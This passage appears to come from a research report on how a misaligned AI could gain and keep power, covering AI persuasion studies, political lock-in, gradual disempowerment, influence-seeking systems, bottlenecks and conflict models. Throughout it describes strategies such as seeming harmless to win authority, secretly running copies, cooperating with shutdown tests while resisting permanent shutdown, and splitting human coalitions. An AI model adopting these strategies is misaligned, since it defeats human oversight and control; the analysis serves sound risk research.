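An AI system might also gain influence by persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled humans in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, typically discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did paid research in advance and competed for a £1,000 prize. AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

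AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from the amount of information it provides. AI wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. A misaligned system could therefore persuade people without a good case.

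AI also persuaded people to donate small amounts of money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. So a system that talked to each person once would have little lasting influence over their opinions. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, but nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

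A system could get around this by persuading someone to take an action with lasting effects. If a manager gives the shop's system access to the company's main bank account, the access remains after the argument's effect has faded, unless someone thinks to review it. The experiments provide little evidence about whether AI could persuade someone to make a decision like that. The participants didn't know their persuaders and had little at stake, while a manager might ask a colleague or take a week to think.

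The humans in these comparisons also had no AI to help them. In a real campaign, both sides could use the same models, and their advantages might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence could then go to the companies that supply the models, because they can decide which positions a model will argue for. This would be a serious concentration of power among humans. A misaligned system would benefit from it only if its developers failed to notice what the system was arguing for, or it had escaped their control.

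There is less evidence about how far people simply do what AI recommends. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study by Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) titled *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models in practice, distinguishes disempowerment from deference. This distinction seems right, because a patient who defers to a good doctor can still ask questions, get a second opinion or change doctors.

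### Changing the rules

Government authority is an especially valuable kind of influence, because whoever has it can change the rules for everyone else. Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues that this makes politics particularly prone to increasing returns. People in power can pass laws that help them stay in power, so a small advantage can become a large one. For example, a party that wins an election by two seats might redraw the electoral districts so that it wins the next one by ten. Arthur's theory of competing technologies has no equivalent, since a technology can't change the rules it competes under.

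Pierson adds that power can become harder to see as it becomes more unequal. At first, one side has to impose its wishes openly. Later its opponents stop resisting because they expect to lose, and eventually they may accept the arrangement as right, so open conflict becomes rarer. If AI systems gained political influence in this way, a lack of disputes between humans and AI would be weak evidence that humans were still in control.

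Political mistakes are also hard to reverse. A company with a bad product loses customers to its competitors, but a government department rarely has any competitors. Politicians sometimes make rules difficult to change so that their successors can't undo them. They also tend to ignore problems that will arise after the next election. Pierson quotes David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 didn't want to waste political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Governments can sometimes make everyone switch to a new standard at once, as Britain's did when it adopted metric units, but Pierson doubts that they will often do this when switching is expensive.

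All of this favours people who already hold office. An AI system can't vote or stand for election, so it begins outside the loop that Pierson describes, but it could benefit by working for someone inside it. A candidate who wins with an AI system's campaign plan has a reason to keep using the system in government, to give it access to official data, and to relax any law that gets in the way. Slow political processes might delay these changes, but they would also make them harder to undo.

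### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., January 2025) argues that humans could permanently lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. As *Who's in Charge?* summarises the argument, AI systems will outcompete people in more and more of these roles, and as people become less central to the economy and culture, they will be less able to keep either aligned with human values.

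Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people lost influence over the economy, culture and the state, each loss would reinforce the others. If people lose their wages, they have less money to support a political campaign. If a government gets most of its revenue from AI companies, it has less reason to listen to voters. And if AI systems produce most of the news and entertainment, they could affect what people think is normal or worth resisting.

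How far this would go depends on how strong the connections are. Suppose automation directly reduces human influence by 10 percentage points in each of the three areas. If every point lost in one area causes a further loss of 0.2 points in each of the other two, the total loss is about 17 points in each area. At 0.4, it is 50 points. At 0.5, each round of losses causes another just as large, and the process stops only when no influence is left. Nobody has measured how strong these connections are, and it isn't obvious how to measure them.

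Critics have questioned whether losing influence gradually would be so bad or so hard to stop. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If AI systems are aligned, letting them make decisions could give people more of what they want, and refusing could be a grave mistake. The essay also suggests that people could deal with the problems as they appear, since a gradual process should leave time to react, while an AI takeover or a coup might not. Its guess is that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as a catastrophe caused by misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

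One reply is that "aligned" can mean several things. Every AI system might do exactly what its developer wants, while competition between the systems' owners leads to a result that no owner wanted. This kind of alignment wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment. Alignment with the interests of humanity as a whole might, but it is much harder to achieve.

Noticing a problem may not be enough either. Scientists have warned governments about climate change for decades, and emissions are still too high. Pierson's account of politicians who ignore distant problems supports this reply, and AI might make this worse if companies used it to influence public opinion. But the analogy is imperfect, because climate change mostly harms people far away or in the future, whereas people who lose their jobs notice immediately and can vote.

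Voters could also tax AI companies or require them to share their profits, so that people kept an income without working. This would probably work as long as voters could enforce it. But wealth and connections don't always protect a group when the economy changes. The English aristocracy owned most of the land and dominated politics before the Industrial Revolution, yet much of the new wealth went to other people.

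*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. Mass unemployment might lead to riots, strikes or a change of government long before people lost most of their influence. Such disruption could slow this loss of influence, or speed it up if a frightened government relied on AI to keep order.

A less dramatic version could begin sooner. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI systems before they compete with AI systems working alone. If these teams are cheaper but their work reflects human values less well, it could still replace what people do without AI, even though every job would still have a human in it.

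Gradual disempowerment avoids the most difficult premise in the argument from accumulation, that a misaligned system grows faster than everyone else, because humans give their share of power away. For the same reason, it gives only limited support to the claim that a misaligned system could use a little power to gain much more. The power might go to many AI systems, or to the people who own them, and perhaps no single system could use it for its own ends.

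### Power sought and power handed over

Suppose two companies each use an AI system that approves $50 million of purchases a year. One system got this authority by exaggerating the mistakes of the staff it replaced, and the other got it because it was cheaper. Only the first has engaged in misaligned power-seeking, although both have the same authority. The difference might become visible only when the companies try to take the authority back.

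*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how people could come to give power to a system that seeks it. Developers search through a huge number of possible behaviors and keep those that score well in training. A system that sought only influence would score well too, because doing a job well is a good way to get more responsibility. Developers therefore couldn't use scores alone to distinguish it from a system that aimed only to do the job. After deployment, it would continue to be useful and look harmless, and people would give it the power it sought.

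Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, but its developers intended only one goal. However, training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its scores. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default, and possible but less likely that they would appear almost every time despite a serious effort to prevent them.

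The selection could continue after training. Suppose influence-seeking systems begin with 1% of all the authority that people have given to AI. Suppose also that people expand these systems' authority by 50% a year and other systems' by 10%, because the influence-seekers look for new tasks and avoid causing alarm. The influence-seekers would have half of the total after about 15 years. If people also found and withdrew 30% of the influence-seekers' authority each year, it would grow by only 5% a year and their share would shrink.

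Christiano calls efforts to find and suppress influence-seeking systems "immune systems", and expects them to work only while they have some advantage in understanding over their targets. If people give more authority to systems that seem harmless, seeming harmless becomes the best way for a system to get authority. If other AI systems do the checking, some of them may also be seeking influence. These are good reasons to doubt checks that rely on how a system appears to behave, but weaker objections to limits that don't depend on detection, such as never letting one system both order goods and pay for them.

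"Influence" in Christiano's essay covers any kind of control, including control of weapons. A commenter complains that a news article took the word to mean skill at persuading people, which made the scenario sound as if it involved no force.

### When the lender can't take it back

Most of an AI system's authority comes with its job, as a purchasing officer's does, and the company can take it back. The system has power it can use against the company only if it can keep some of that power after the company decides to take it back, or can stop the company from doing so.

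A misaligned AI system could use its delegated authority to gain resources that it would keep even if it lost that authority. For example, a purchasing system might award a contract to a firm that secretly runs a copy of it. If the company using the system then shut it down, the copy would be unaffected. Ordinary audits might catch this, since it is a form of embezzlement.

The system could also become too difficult to remove. Suppose a city lets an AI system run its water supply, and each year 20 of the original 100 human operators leave and are not replaced. The city could probably manage without the system after one year, but after four years it would have only 20 operators. It could borrow some from a neighbouring city, unless that city had automated its water supply too. So automation that looks reversible to each city could become irreversible once all of them have automated.

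*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that dependence doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment, because people can depend on a system and still direct it. Disempowerment is permanent only if they lose both their influence and every realistic way to restore it, though they might keep their formal authority. A city council, for example, could keep passing resolutions about the water supply long after it had lost the ability to carry them out.

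Christiano thinks the greatest danger begins when society can no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. An influence-seeking system gains more by behaving well until then, but afterwards it might gain more by joining in a collapse and keeping what it controls. The first failures might come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, and then set off others.

Control could also disappear without any visible disaster. In another of Christiano's examples, military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. They panic and try to respond, but they have to act through the same automated institutions. Their authority had depended on the system's cooperation for some time, but they had no reason to notice until that cooperation stopped.

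A city could check how much it depends on the AI system that manages its water supply by working without that system for one day a year. This would keep some operators in practice and show which tasks had become difficult without the system, though it would cost money that a less careful city could save. It would reveal less about whether the system would resist a permanent shutdown, because a system trying to keep its influence would have good reason to cooperate with a one-day test.

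## Diminishing returns and the costs of holding power

A misaligned AI system might stop gaining power even if nobody tried to stop it. It could run short of a resource that grows more slowly than its others, reach the limits of what intelligence can achieve, use most of its gains to keep what it already has, or have enough power for its goal. A permanent limit would protect humans only if it took effect before the system became too powerful for them to stop, and a temporary one would help only if they used the extra time.

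### The part that stays slow

Suppose the online shop's AI system wants to sell a new kitchen gadget. Bringing it to market takes 100 days: 90 for design and paperwork, and 10 for a laboratory to run the gadget continuously and see whether it overheats. The AI system can speed up everything except the test:

| Speed of the AI system's work | Total time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 days | – |
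| 10 times | 19 days | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 days | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 10.1 days | 9.9 times |

Because a tenth of the process stays slow, the whole process can never go more than ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people who work with AI, where the novel parts of a task limit the speedup in the same way as the ten-day test.

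When the AI system works 100 times as fast, the test takes up 92% of the remaining time. Economists call a similar pattern the Baumol effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* presents a model in which tasks that only humans can do make up a growing share of the cost of research and eventually set its pace. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Aghion and colleagues found in 2017 that AI could in principle replace people in producing ideas and cause explosive growth, but that the sectors hardest to improve would still hold the economy back.

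Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays the same, while Gustafson's law describes what happens if people use the extra speed to do more. In 90 days, the faster AI system could design 100 gadgets, and a laboratory with enough benches could test them all in the next ten days. Each gadget would still take 100 days, but the shop would have 100 times as many to sell.

A limit on how fast power grows is also different from a limit on how much can be gained. Suppose the number of robot factories doubles every two years, and AI makes the whole process ten times as fast. The factories would then multiply a thousandfold in two years instead of 20. The slow tenth of the process would have prevented an even faster expansion, but humans would still have very little time to respond.

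The slow part can also shrink. If a simulation replaced half of the ten-day test, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 to 20. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that companies could profitably automate only 4.6% of tasks. If that were right and all tasks took equal time, doing those tasks instantly would speed up the work overall by only about 5%. But the estimate depends on what AI can do and what it costs, and both have changed a great deal since then.

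*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) distinguishes permanent bottlenecks from temporary ones. While computing power is limited, a physical task may still need humans just because automating it would take too much computing. If computing power can grow without limit, human labour remains necessary as long as automating some essential physical task would take infinite computing. It's hard to think of such a task, since human brains manage physical work with a finite amount of computation.

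Shortages of equipment and energy usually cause delays as well. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes how a country's AI capabilities might grow quickly and then level off. A country could have plenty of AI chips but too little electricity or cooling water to use them. The shortage gives it a reason to build more capacity, which takes time. Buying from abroad may keep growth going a little longer. The paper's model has no numbers yet, so it can't show how long each delay would last. Cunningham and colleagues note that more capable AI raises income, which can pay for the computers and data that were in short supply.

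Experiments are harder to scale up, especially experiments on people. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies probably won't let AI developers rapidly expand experiments such as drug tests and new economic policies. They also point out that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, partly because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that some teenagers can drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice. A future AI system might need no more practice than that. This reply is good where the problem is the number of attempts, but weaker where each attempt takes a fixed time, because a study that follows patients for five years takes five years however much the researchers learn from each patient.

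Most bottlenecks therefore seem to delay a misaligned system rather than stop it, and they slow down humans and their AI systems too. They would hold back a misaligned system more than its rivals mainly if humans controlled whatever was scarce. A government can order a new power station, but the shop's AI system would have to buy electricity from someone who could refuse to sell it.

### What more intelligence can achieve

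Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many important tasks have an "irreducible error" that no amount of intelligence can remove, as with predicting a fair coin toss, and that humans are already close to that limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chess is different because fast calculation gives a computer a decisive advantage.

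The AI Futures Project accepts that there is a limit but sees no reason to put it at the human level. Someone in 1980 might have thought that professional pundits were as good as forecasters could get. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and others did better still by combining many people's forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they never meant a fixed number. Better polls make elections easier to predict, and people get better at forecasting as their tools, including AI, improve. They claim that forecasting needs relatively little computation, so a team of experts with simple tools can get nearly all the available benefit.

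*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that if any help from AI counts as human ability, then by definition AI can't outperform humans. It compares this with chess, where Garry Kasparov argued until at least 2017 that a human and a computer together could beat the best computer, though by the essay's account the human had stopped being useful around 2013. The essay also reports a projection by the Forecasting Research Institute that language models will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. That would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do much better than trained humans, but a clear lead over teams of experts would refute it.

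The evidence on persuasion doesn't settle the matter either. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI changed people's opinions more than elite debaters did, but the participants risked at most a £1 bonus. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised a test in which people gave £20 to charity, on the grounds that people often give to charity anyway. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites suicides linked to chatbots as evidence that AI can lead people to harm themselves. Even if the chatbots were responsible, this wouldn't show that an AI system could reliably persuade a particular person, such as the manager of a power station.

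A small advantage in forecasting can also matter a lot if a system uses it often enough. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know, an event has a 60% chance of happening. An AI system estimates 60% and a team of experts estimates 58%. If they start equally rich, save at the same rate and bet on 1,000 such events in the kind of market that Blume and Easley describe, the AI system will typically end up about 2.3 times as rich as the team. After 10,000 events, it will typically be about 3,800 times as rich. But the experts would probably notice their losses long before then and start copying the AI system's forecasts.

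Limits of this kind could be permanent, but they apply to one ability at a time. An AI system that predicted elections no better than humans could still be far better at finding security holes or designing machines. Superhuman intelligence is also not always necessary for gaining power over people. The East India Company took control of much of India with merchants and soldiers of ordinary ability. A misaligned system with similar ability might not need to be more intelligent if it had millions of copies, though it would need computers to run them.

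### The cost of keeping power

A large organisation spends part of its effort coordinating its own members. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Brooks's law, according to which the effort spent on communication grows with the square of a team's size, because the number of pairs of people grows that way. A team of 10 has 45 pairs, and a team of 100 has 4,950.

Suppose each copy of the shop's AI system earns $6 a day, and each pair of copies costs one cent a day to keep in agreement. With 600 copies, the system keeps about $1,800 a day. With 1,200 copies, it earns twice as much but spends all but $6 on coordination. If nothing changed, there would be a permanent limit to its growth.

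Organisations avoid most of this overhead by limiting who talks to whom. If every ten copies report to a coordinator, and every ten coordinators report to another, only about a tenth of all copies need to be coordinators, however large the system becomes, so coordination no longer imposes the same ceiling. But information has to pass through more layers as the system grows, and some of it may arrive late or get lost.

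The historian Paul Kennedy argued in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) that powerful states tend to take on more commitments than their economies can support. They spend heavily on armies to protect what they hold, which leaves less for investment, so their economies fall behind and their commitments become harder to meet. Habsburg Spain received enormous amounts of silver from the Americas, but it fought on so many fronts that its kings repeatedly failed to pay their debts. Kennedy thought the United States was at risk of the same "imperial overstretch".

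His critics doubted that this explained America's problems. The political scientist Samuel Huntington blamed high consumption instead of military spending. Joseph Nye pointed out that defence had fallen from about 10% of American output in the 1950s to about 6% in the late 1980s. The Soviet Union, which spent a much larger share of its output on its military, collapsed in 1991, while the United States remained the world's most powerful country. Overextension therefore seems to be a danger for some states, but growing larger doesn't always make the military burden heavier.

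The states Kennedy studied also had rivals, so part of their costs came from opposition. The limit on their size was too high to protect the people they conquered. Spain ruled large parts of the Americas for about 300 years, despite its debts.

Copies of one AI system might avoid some of the difficulties of running an empire. A Spanish king had to pay his governors, wait months for their reports, and worry that they were stealing from him. Copies can exchange information in seconds, and if they share a goal, they have little reason to steal from one another.

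However, identical copies don't necessarily share a goal. Suppose the shop's AI system wants to grow the account it manages. A copy managing a different account would want to grow that one instead, so the two might compete for the same customers. Even copies that want the same thing could come to disagree about what to do if they do different work. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in their essay *AI as Social Technology*, doubt that even artificial general intelligence would lead to a "truly post-human bureaucracy". Nobody yet knows how much the need to coordinate would hinder a very large population of copies, but if the copies trust one another, it is more likely to slow growth than to stop it.

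### When an AI can't trust its successors

A misaligned system might decide not to build a more powerful AI because it couldn't be sure of controlling the new system. The economist Gans modeled this idea in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018).

Gans starts with a "jungle economy", in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips begins with no strength and can spend resources to become stronger. Suppose there are 100 people with $100 each. The AI must spend $2 to become stronger than the weakest person, another $4 to overtake the next, another $6 for the one after that, and so on. It stops at about the 50th person, because overtaking that person would cost $100, which is all the AI could take from them. If the cost rose by only 80 cents each time, overtaking even the strongest person would cost $80, and the AI would take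 everything. Because the AI starts with nothing, its first step has to be free or nearly free, and it has to pay for each later step with what it has taken from weaker people.

Gans then changes the model so that the AI has to switch on a second AI, one that specialises in gaining power, to become stronger. This specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI and would use everything it could take, including the paperclip AI's own resources, to gain more power. The paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on. It will still build AIs that do research, because they have no power to take anything. These research AIs won't build a power-seeking AI either, for the same reason the paperclip AI doesn't. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI could get resources only through voluntary trade.

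The result needs several assumptions:

1. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals.
2. Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it.
3. The first AI can't give the specialist a goal that makes it hand over what it gains.
4. The first AI understands all this in advance.

Gans considers whether an AI might be better than humans at choosing a specialist successor's goals. The AI could tell the specialist to gain a certain amount of power, hand over the resources and switch itself off. But the specialist could never be completely certain that it had finished, and because switching itself off would be irreversible, it might keep gaining power just in case.

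The assumption that an AI can't improve by itself looks weaker. Gans acknowledges that his result would fail if a single AI could learn to gain power while keeping its original goals, and that the AI might then take everything. He leaves open whether this is possible. The shop's AI system has already gained power without a specialist, by renting computers and running copies of itself. If it can trust its copies, they can help it gain more.

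Even a small chance of success could be enough to justify building a successor. Suppose the paperclip AI can make a million paperclips by itself. If there is a 1% chance that a powerful successor would share its goal and make a billion, building the successor yields ten million on average. The AI has even more reason to take the risk if humans plan to replace it soon, because it then has little to lose.

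Gans's conclusion that voluntary trade can't make humans worse off is also too strong. If a rich AI buys most of the farmland near a city, each seller may be happy with the price, but people who never owned land will pay more for food.

If the assumptions did hold, the ceiling would be well below the level needed to disempower humans by force, since the AI couldn't take anything from anyone. But the ceiling would last only until the AI found a reliable way to give a successor its own goals. Humans are trying to solve the same problem, and a misaligned system that helped with their research might learn the answer first.

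### Having enough

Some goals don't require much power. If a system only wants $1 million and already has $990,000, taking over a government would gain it very little. In Gans's model, the AI takes all the resources only if even the last of them would help it make more paperclips. If it wanted less than the total, humans would keep the rest.

How much power a system seeks depends on how it values further gains. Suppose a system wants only to keep $1 million safe, and its chance of doing so is 90% with 10 units of power, 99% with 100 and 99.9% with 1,000. Each tenfold increase in power carries a 1% risk that people will discover the system and shut it down. Going from 10 to 100 units raises its chance of success from 90% to about 98%. Once it has safely reached 100 units, its chance is 99%, and going to 1,000 would lower that to 98.9%, so it stops at 100.

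A system that wanted as much power as possible would accept a 1% risk of losing everything every time it could increase its power tenfold. Even steeply diminishing returns might not stop a system early. If it valued each tenfold increase equally, and valued both one unit of power and being shut down at zero, it would keep taking the 1% risk until it had increased its power tenfold from one unit 99 times, which would be more power than could exist.

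Bostrom argues that modest goals can have the same effect. A system whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it might keep making more in case it miscounted. If the goal is exactly one million, extra paperclips would spoil the result, but the system might still use more and more resources to count the paperclips and check their quality. In the example with the $1 million, the system stopped because more power was risky. If gaining more power took no resources and carried no risk, the system would always have a reason to raise its chance of success a little further, such as from 99.9% to 99.99%. It would also never stop if it valued security so much that no drawback could outweigh even a tiny improvement.

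A goal that seems modest can also justify a lot of power if the system wants to protect the result for a very long time. A system with a 1% chance of losing its money each year has only about a 37% chance of keeping it for a century. Reducing the yearly risk to 0.1% would raise that to about 90%. The risks it had to consider would include humans who might switch it off.

A system with limited aims could therefore permanently stop accumulating power well before it threatened anyone, but only if it was satisfied with a reasonable chance of success over a reasonable time. Developers might try to train systems to have such aims, but they couldn't rely on a misaligned system having them, because its objectives had already gone wrong.

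The limit is also less useful when there are many systems. Suppose 100 misaligned systems each have $1 million. If 99 of them seek no more, while the last one reinvests everything and doubles its money every year, then after seven years the last one will have more than the other 99 combined.

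## Opposition from humans and other AI systems

A misaligned AI system that gains power at other people's expense gives them a reason to fight back. Weaker sides in a conflict often gain on stronger ones rather than falling further behind, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. He explains in *The Paradox of Power* (1991) that poorer sides have more reason to fight, so they put a larger share of their resources into it.

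### The paradox of power

In Hirshleifer's model, two sides each divide their resources between producing and fighting. Everything they produce goes into one pool, and they split the pool according to how much they spend on fighting, F1 and F2. Side 1's share is

F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

The exponent m, called decisiveness, measures how strongly an advantage in effort turns into an advantage in outcome. A side that puts twice as much effort into fighting as its opponent gets 67% of the pool if m is 1 and 94% if m is 4.

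Suppose the stronger side has 300 units of resources, the weaker side has 100, and each makes the best choice it can given what the other does:

| Decisiveness (m) | Stronger side spends on fighting | Weaker side spends on fighting | Stronger side's income | Weaker side's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 129 | 100 | 107 | 64 |
| 4 | 138 | 100 | 127 | 35 |
| 10 | 129 | 100 | 159 | 13 |

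When m is 1, both sides end up with the same income. They are fighting over the same pool, and each extra unit either side spends on fighting shrinks it by one unit, so both want to spend 100, which is everything the weaker side has. The stronger side produces 200 with the rest of its resources and loses half of it. When m is 4, the stronger side ends up with about 3.7 times the weaker side's income, up from its original lead of three to one. With these resources, the paradox disappears once m is above about 3.4.

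*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) shows that the two sides' incomes become equal only if their resources aren't too different. When m is 1, the stronger side can have at most three times as much as the weaker one. But a much weaker side can still improve its position. Suppose a misaligned system has 1 unit and humans have 999. The system spends its unit on fighting, and humans do best by spending about 31. The system then gets 3.2% of the output, although it started with 0.1% of the resources. Humans could reduce its share by spending more, but in this model they would end up with less output themselves.

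Humans might have advantages that the basic formula ignores, such as owning the computers the system runs on. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) uses a version with an extra term for one side's built-in advantage, such as better military technology or favourable geography. If each unit of human effort counted 99 times as much as the system's, the system would end up with about 0.3%.

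Higher productivity can also be a disadvantage in this model. If two sides have equal resources but one is twice as productive, the more productive side gives up more output by fighting, so it fights less and gets only 41% of the pool when m is 1. A misaligned system that could earn a lot by honest work would therefore have less reason to fight over what others produce.

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the model in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people. The players mostly chose what the model predicts for self-interested people, and the results supported the paradox. Players who kept the same partner learned to cooperate a little, which left more for both.

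These experiments show that people respond to the incentives in the model, but the experimenters chose the value of m. Nobody knows what m would be in a conflict between humans and an AI system. In 2007, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate such a formula from real conflicts.

### Repeated fights and elimination

Hirshleifer's model assumes a single round in which neither side can eliminate the other. Both assumptions matter a great deal for a misaligned system that starts small.

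If each side's income becomes its resources for the next round, the same model can produce a loop that helps the weaker side catch up or one that helps the stronger side pull away. When m is 1, the system that started with 0.1% has 3.2% after one round, 18% after two, 42% after three and 50% after four. When m is 4, a side that starts with three times its opponent's resources has 3.7 times as much after one round, 4.9 times after two and 10.5 times after four.

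The first result requires humans to keep splitting their output with a system that they could switch off, so it is less alarming than it looks. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) notes that the formula can describe either a share of the prize or the probability of winning all of it. Under the second interpretation, the system has a 3.2% chance of taking everything and a 96.8% chance of losing everything in the first round, so it would probably hide rather than fight.

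Indecisive fights help the weaker side, which at first is the misaligned system. If the system became stronger than humans, indecisive fights would help humans instead. A system that starts small would therefore have the best chance of gaining complete control if fights were indecisive while it was weak and decisive once it was strong. This could happen if, for example, it survived early on by hiding copies of itself and later developed a weapon that humans couldn't resist.

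The usual formula is also unrealistic about surrender, because a side that spends nothing loses everything to an opponent who spends anything. In a 1989 paper, Hirshleifer suggests an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of their ratio. He thinks it is more realistic when there are places to hide, information is poor, or the winner gets tired or distracted. In one of his examples, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66, while the second does best by spending nothing, which still leaves it 6.7% of the prize.

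Both features could matter for the online shop's AI system. If its copies are on computers that nobody has identified, a defeat might not eliminate it. It could also have much more at stake than the people it takes from. An accountant who finds $1,000 missing might write off the loss because an investigation would cost more. That would be sensible for the company if the loss really was only $1,000.

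Whether power leads to more power can also depend on how its holder is allowed to use it. *Ruling the Roost* describes an experiment in which groups of six players competed repeatedly for chickens. When the rules allowed patronage, in which powerful players reward others for their support, the top player won almost half of the chickens on average and the bottom player won 2%. Without patronage, the top player won 20% and the bottom player 13%, and winning a chicken made a player less likely to win more. Even with patronage, the results were less unequal than theory predicted. A misaligned system might therefore gain more from spending money on allies than from spending the same amount on fighting alone.

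### When opponents combine

A system that would probably lose to all of its opponents together might still beat them one at a time. Suppose it has 20 units of power, ten companies have 10 units each, and each side's chance of winning a fight is proportional to the square of its power. If the system fights the companies separately and takes the resources of each one it beats, it has about a 59% chance of beating all ten. If the companies fight together from the start, its chance is less than 4%.

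Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will tend to resist any state that threatens to dominate the rest, by arming themselves or forming alliances. Defense Priorities (2024), an American foreign policy think tank, gives the usual reason, which is that states want to stay independent and have no world government to protect them. If the theory is right, opposition to a misaligned AI system should grow as the system gains power.

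Historical evidence gives this prediction only mixed support. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined eight international systems from more than 2,000 years of history and found no general tendency towards balance. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) includes cases in which balancing failed, one of them in the chapter *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System*. China's warring states formed several alliances against Qin, the strongest of them, but Qin broke these up with bribes and separate deals, and conquered its last six major rivals between 230 and 221 BC.

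Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) describes a review essay on four books about balance-of-power theory. The essay concluded that the stronger versions of the theory can't survive the evidence, though a weak version might. Europe's history from the 16th century to the 20th, when coalitions defeated one would-be conqueror after another, may therefore be a misleading guide to what usually happens.

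Coalitions are hard to form because each member spends its own resources while everyone shares the benefit. If a company spent $3 million tracking down a misaligned system's copies, and this saved it and nine other companies $1 million each, the ten would save $10 million in total, but the company that paid would lose $2 million. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that coalition members can fight over what they win. In their models, forming groups makes conflict less severe overall, but if managing disputes within a group uses any resources, a single coalition of everyone is generally not the most efficient arrangement.

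Rivalry over AI could make human cooperation harder. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues against countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper replies that a country can influence whether its opponent races, and that the winner probably could not dominate everyone else. But countries that expect the winner to dominate might even start a war to stop a rival. They would then have little attention left for a misaligned system, and each might hesitate to shut down its own most capable AI.

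A coalition would also have to form before the system held more than half of all power. After that, even a coalition of everyone else would be weaker than the system. Davidson similarly thought that a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests in the Americas show how a small force can benefit when its opponents are divided. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and within about two and a half years he captured the capital of the Aztec Empire, which ruled millions of people. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo used these cases to argue that an AI system might take over a large part of the world even if it started with a tiny fraction of the world's resources and only moderately better technology and strategy than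 everyone else.

Historians object that this makes the Spanish force look much smaller than it was. Cortés fought alongside tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities that wanted to defeat the Aztecs. When the Aztecs drove him out of their capital in 1520, killing hundreds of his men, he retreated to Tlaxcala and recovered. Pizarro arrived just after a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother, and he also found local allies. Smallpox killed a large part of the population in Mexico and had probably reached the Incas before Pizarro did. Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that the idea of a few Spaniards quickly completing the conquest is a myth. The last independent Inca state survived until 1572.

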